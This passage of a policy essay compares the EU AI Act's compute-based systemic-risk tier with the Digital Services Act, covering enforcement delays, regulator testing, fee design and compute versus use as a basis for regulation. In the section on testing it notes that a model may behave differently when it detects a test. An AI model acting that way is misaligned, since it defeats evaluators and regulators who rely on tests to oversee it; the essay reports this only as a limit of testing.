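Quick identification doesn't guarantee quick enforcement. A typical platform case takes about two years to reach any final decision. If AI cases take as long and training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the largest models will use about 20 times as much compute at the end of a case as at the start. A decision about a model that nobody uses any more could still set a standard for later models, but would do little about the original danger.

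The most encouraging precedent is the TikTok Lite case, in which TikTok permanently gave up the app's rewards scheme within 105 days. But giving it up cost TikTok very little, whereas an AI developer told to withdraw its main model could lose a large part of its income and would surely go to court.

The Temu case suggests that regulators should run their own tests, because the Commission seems to have learned more from buying chargers than from the annual audits. The AI Office can also test models itself or hire experts to do it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office can evaluate models before release. But testing a model is harder than testing a charger, because a dangerous ability may appear only after long and skilled prompting, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

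Tests will not reveal everything that happens inside a company. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post, according to 高. The Commission gets early notice of a powerful model, but it still depends on the developer to learn what the model has done.

Copying the platform fee would be a mistake, at least in its present form. Its cap depends on net income, and AI developers can spend so much on chips that they lose money despite enormous revenue. A fee of 0.05% of net income would raise nothing from a developer with €20 billion in turnover and no profit, while 0.05% of turnover would raise €10 million. A company that can pay for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP isn't a very persuasive example for the usual objection to charging by turnover, which is that it takes money from companies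 with none to spare. Recruitment is the harder problem. The platform team had the money and still couldn't hire fast enough, and the AI Office has to compete with the companies it supervises for people who can test models.

The conflict between enforcement and trade policy also applies to the AI tier, because many of the leading developers are American. According to Uuk, Henna Virkkunen has said that the EU will keep enforcing its AI rules and seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. The €120 million fine against X gives some reason to believe that enforcement will continue. But an order to withdraw an American company's best model would provoke a much bigger dispute than a fine of that size.

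### Compute, use or harm?

Some researchers think that compute is the wrong basis for the tier. Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued in his 2023 policy brief *Drawing Lines* that tiers should depend on a model's impact on society. He and four colleagues then proposed a two-tier compromise to EU negotiators (Stanford CRFM, 2023). Every provider would have to disclose basic information, at little extra cost, and providers of high-impact models would have further duties. They considered it short-sighted to put all the burden on the companies that build products from the models, because model developers often have more bargaining power.

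The case for looking at use is strong when harm grows with the number of users. Suppose a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the compute threshold, answers ten questions a day for each of 200 million people. If one answer in a million is harmful, it gives 2,000 harmful answers a day. A second model, trained with ten times the compute and therefore above the threshold, answers ten questions a day for each of 10,000 scientists. At the same error rate, it gives one harmful answer every ten days.

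However, one of that second model's answers might help somebody make a biological weapon, and a user count would not reveal that risk. Impact is also visible only after release, when it may be too late to prevent the worst harm. The platform cases show how hard it is to agree on a user count even for a company's own website, and a model's developer may not see the model's users at all.

Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. It is easy to measure, developers know it early, and it is related to what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives compute, capabilities and risk separate roles in regulation, and praises the AI Act for using compute mainly as an initial filter.

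Calling the AI Act's threshold a first filter is a little generous. A first filter would lead to a closer look, which would decide which duties apply. Under the AI Act, all the extra duties apply to a model above the threshold unless its provider proves that they shouldn't. Those duties include evaluating the model, but a developer whose model turns out to be harmless still has to comply with the rest until it wins an exemption. The filter argument therefore supports a fairly low threshold only if the duties that first apply are light. Under the present duties, it also supports raising the threshold as models improve.

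Hacker and colleagues compare the two laws and conclude that the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better. They make three main criticisms of the AI Act. It ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, although older and smaller ones can cause widespread harm, such as non-consensual sexual images. A model could also lose its classification because a better one appeared, even if it was no less dangerous. The legal definition also requires a significant impact on the EU market, a poor fit for discrimination or damage to democracy unless courts read "market" very broadly.

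Hacker and colleagues are right about the definition. Whether an older model discriminates against job applicants has nothing to do with the size of a competitor's model. But a bad definition of systemic risk doesn't make compute a bad triage rule, as they accept. They would let the law recognise that many models can pose systemic risks, then limit the heaviest duties to some of those models for openly practical reasons, such as concentrating enforcement on the most likely sources of harm. The limit could be based on compute, test results or the size of the company.

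Their favourable view of the Digital Services Act needs some qualification. The Act lists a broad range of risks, but only services that fit one of two categories have to assess them, and the Commission took eleven months to place ChatGPT in one. A platform with fewer than 45 million users does not have to assess those risks, however dangerous it is.

The two tiers together cover more than either does alone. A model trained with a great deal of compute falls under the AI Act's tier before many people use it, and a chatbot with a huge audience can fall under the Digital Services Act's tier whatever its compute. The main gap is a model far below 10²⁵ FLOP that is built into hundreds of business products, none of which has 45 million users. Hacker and colleagues give the example of one biased model that affects hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time.

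The AI Act partly accounts for reach by presuming that a model made available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact on the internal market. But to place such a model in the systemic-risk tier on this basis, the Commission would still have to find that its impact was equivalent to that of the most advanced models, and it has not announced any such designation.
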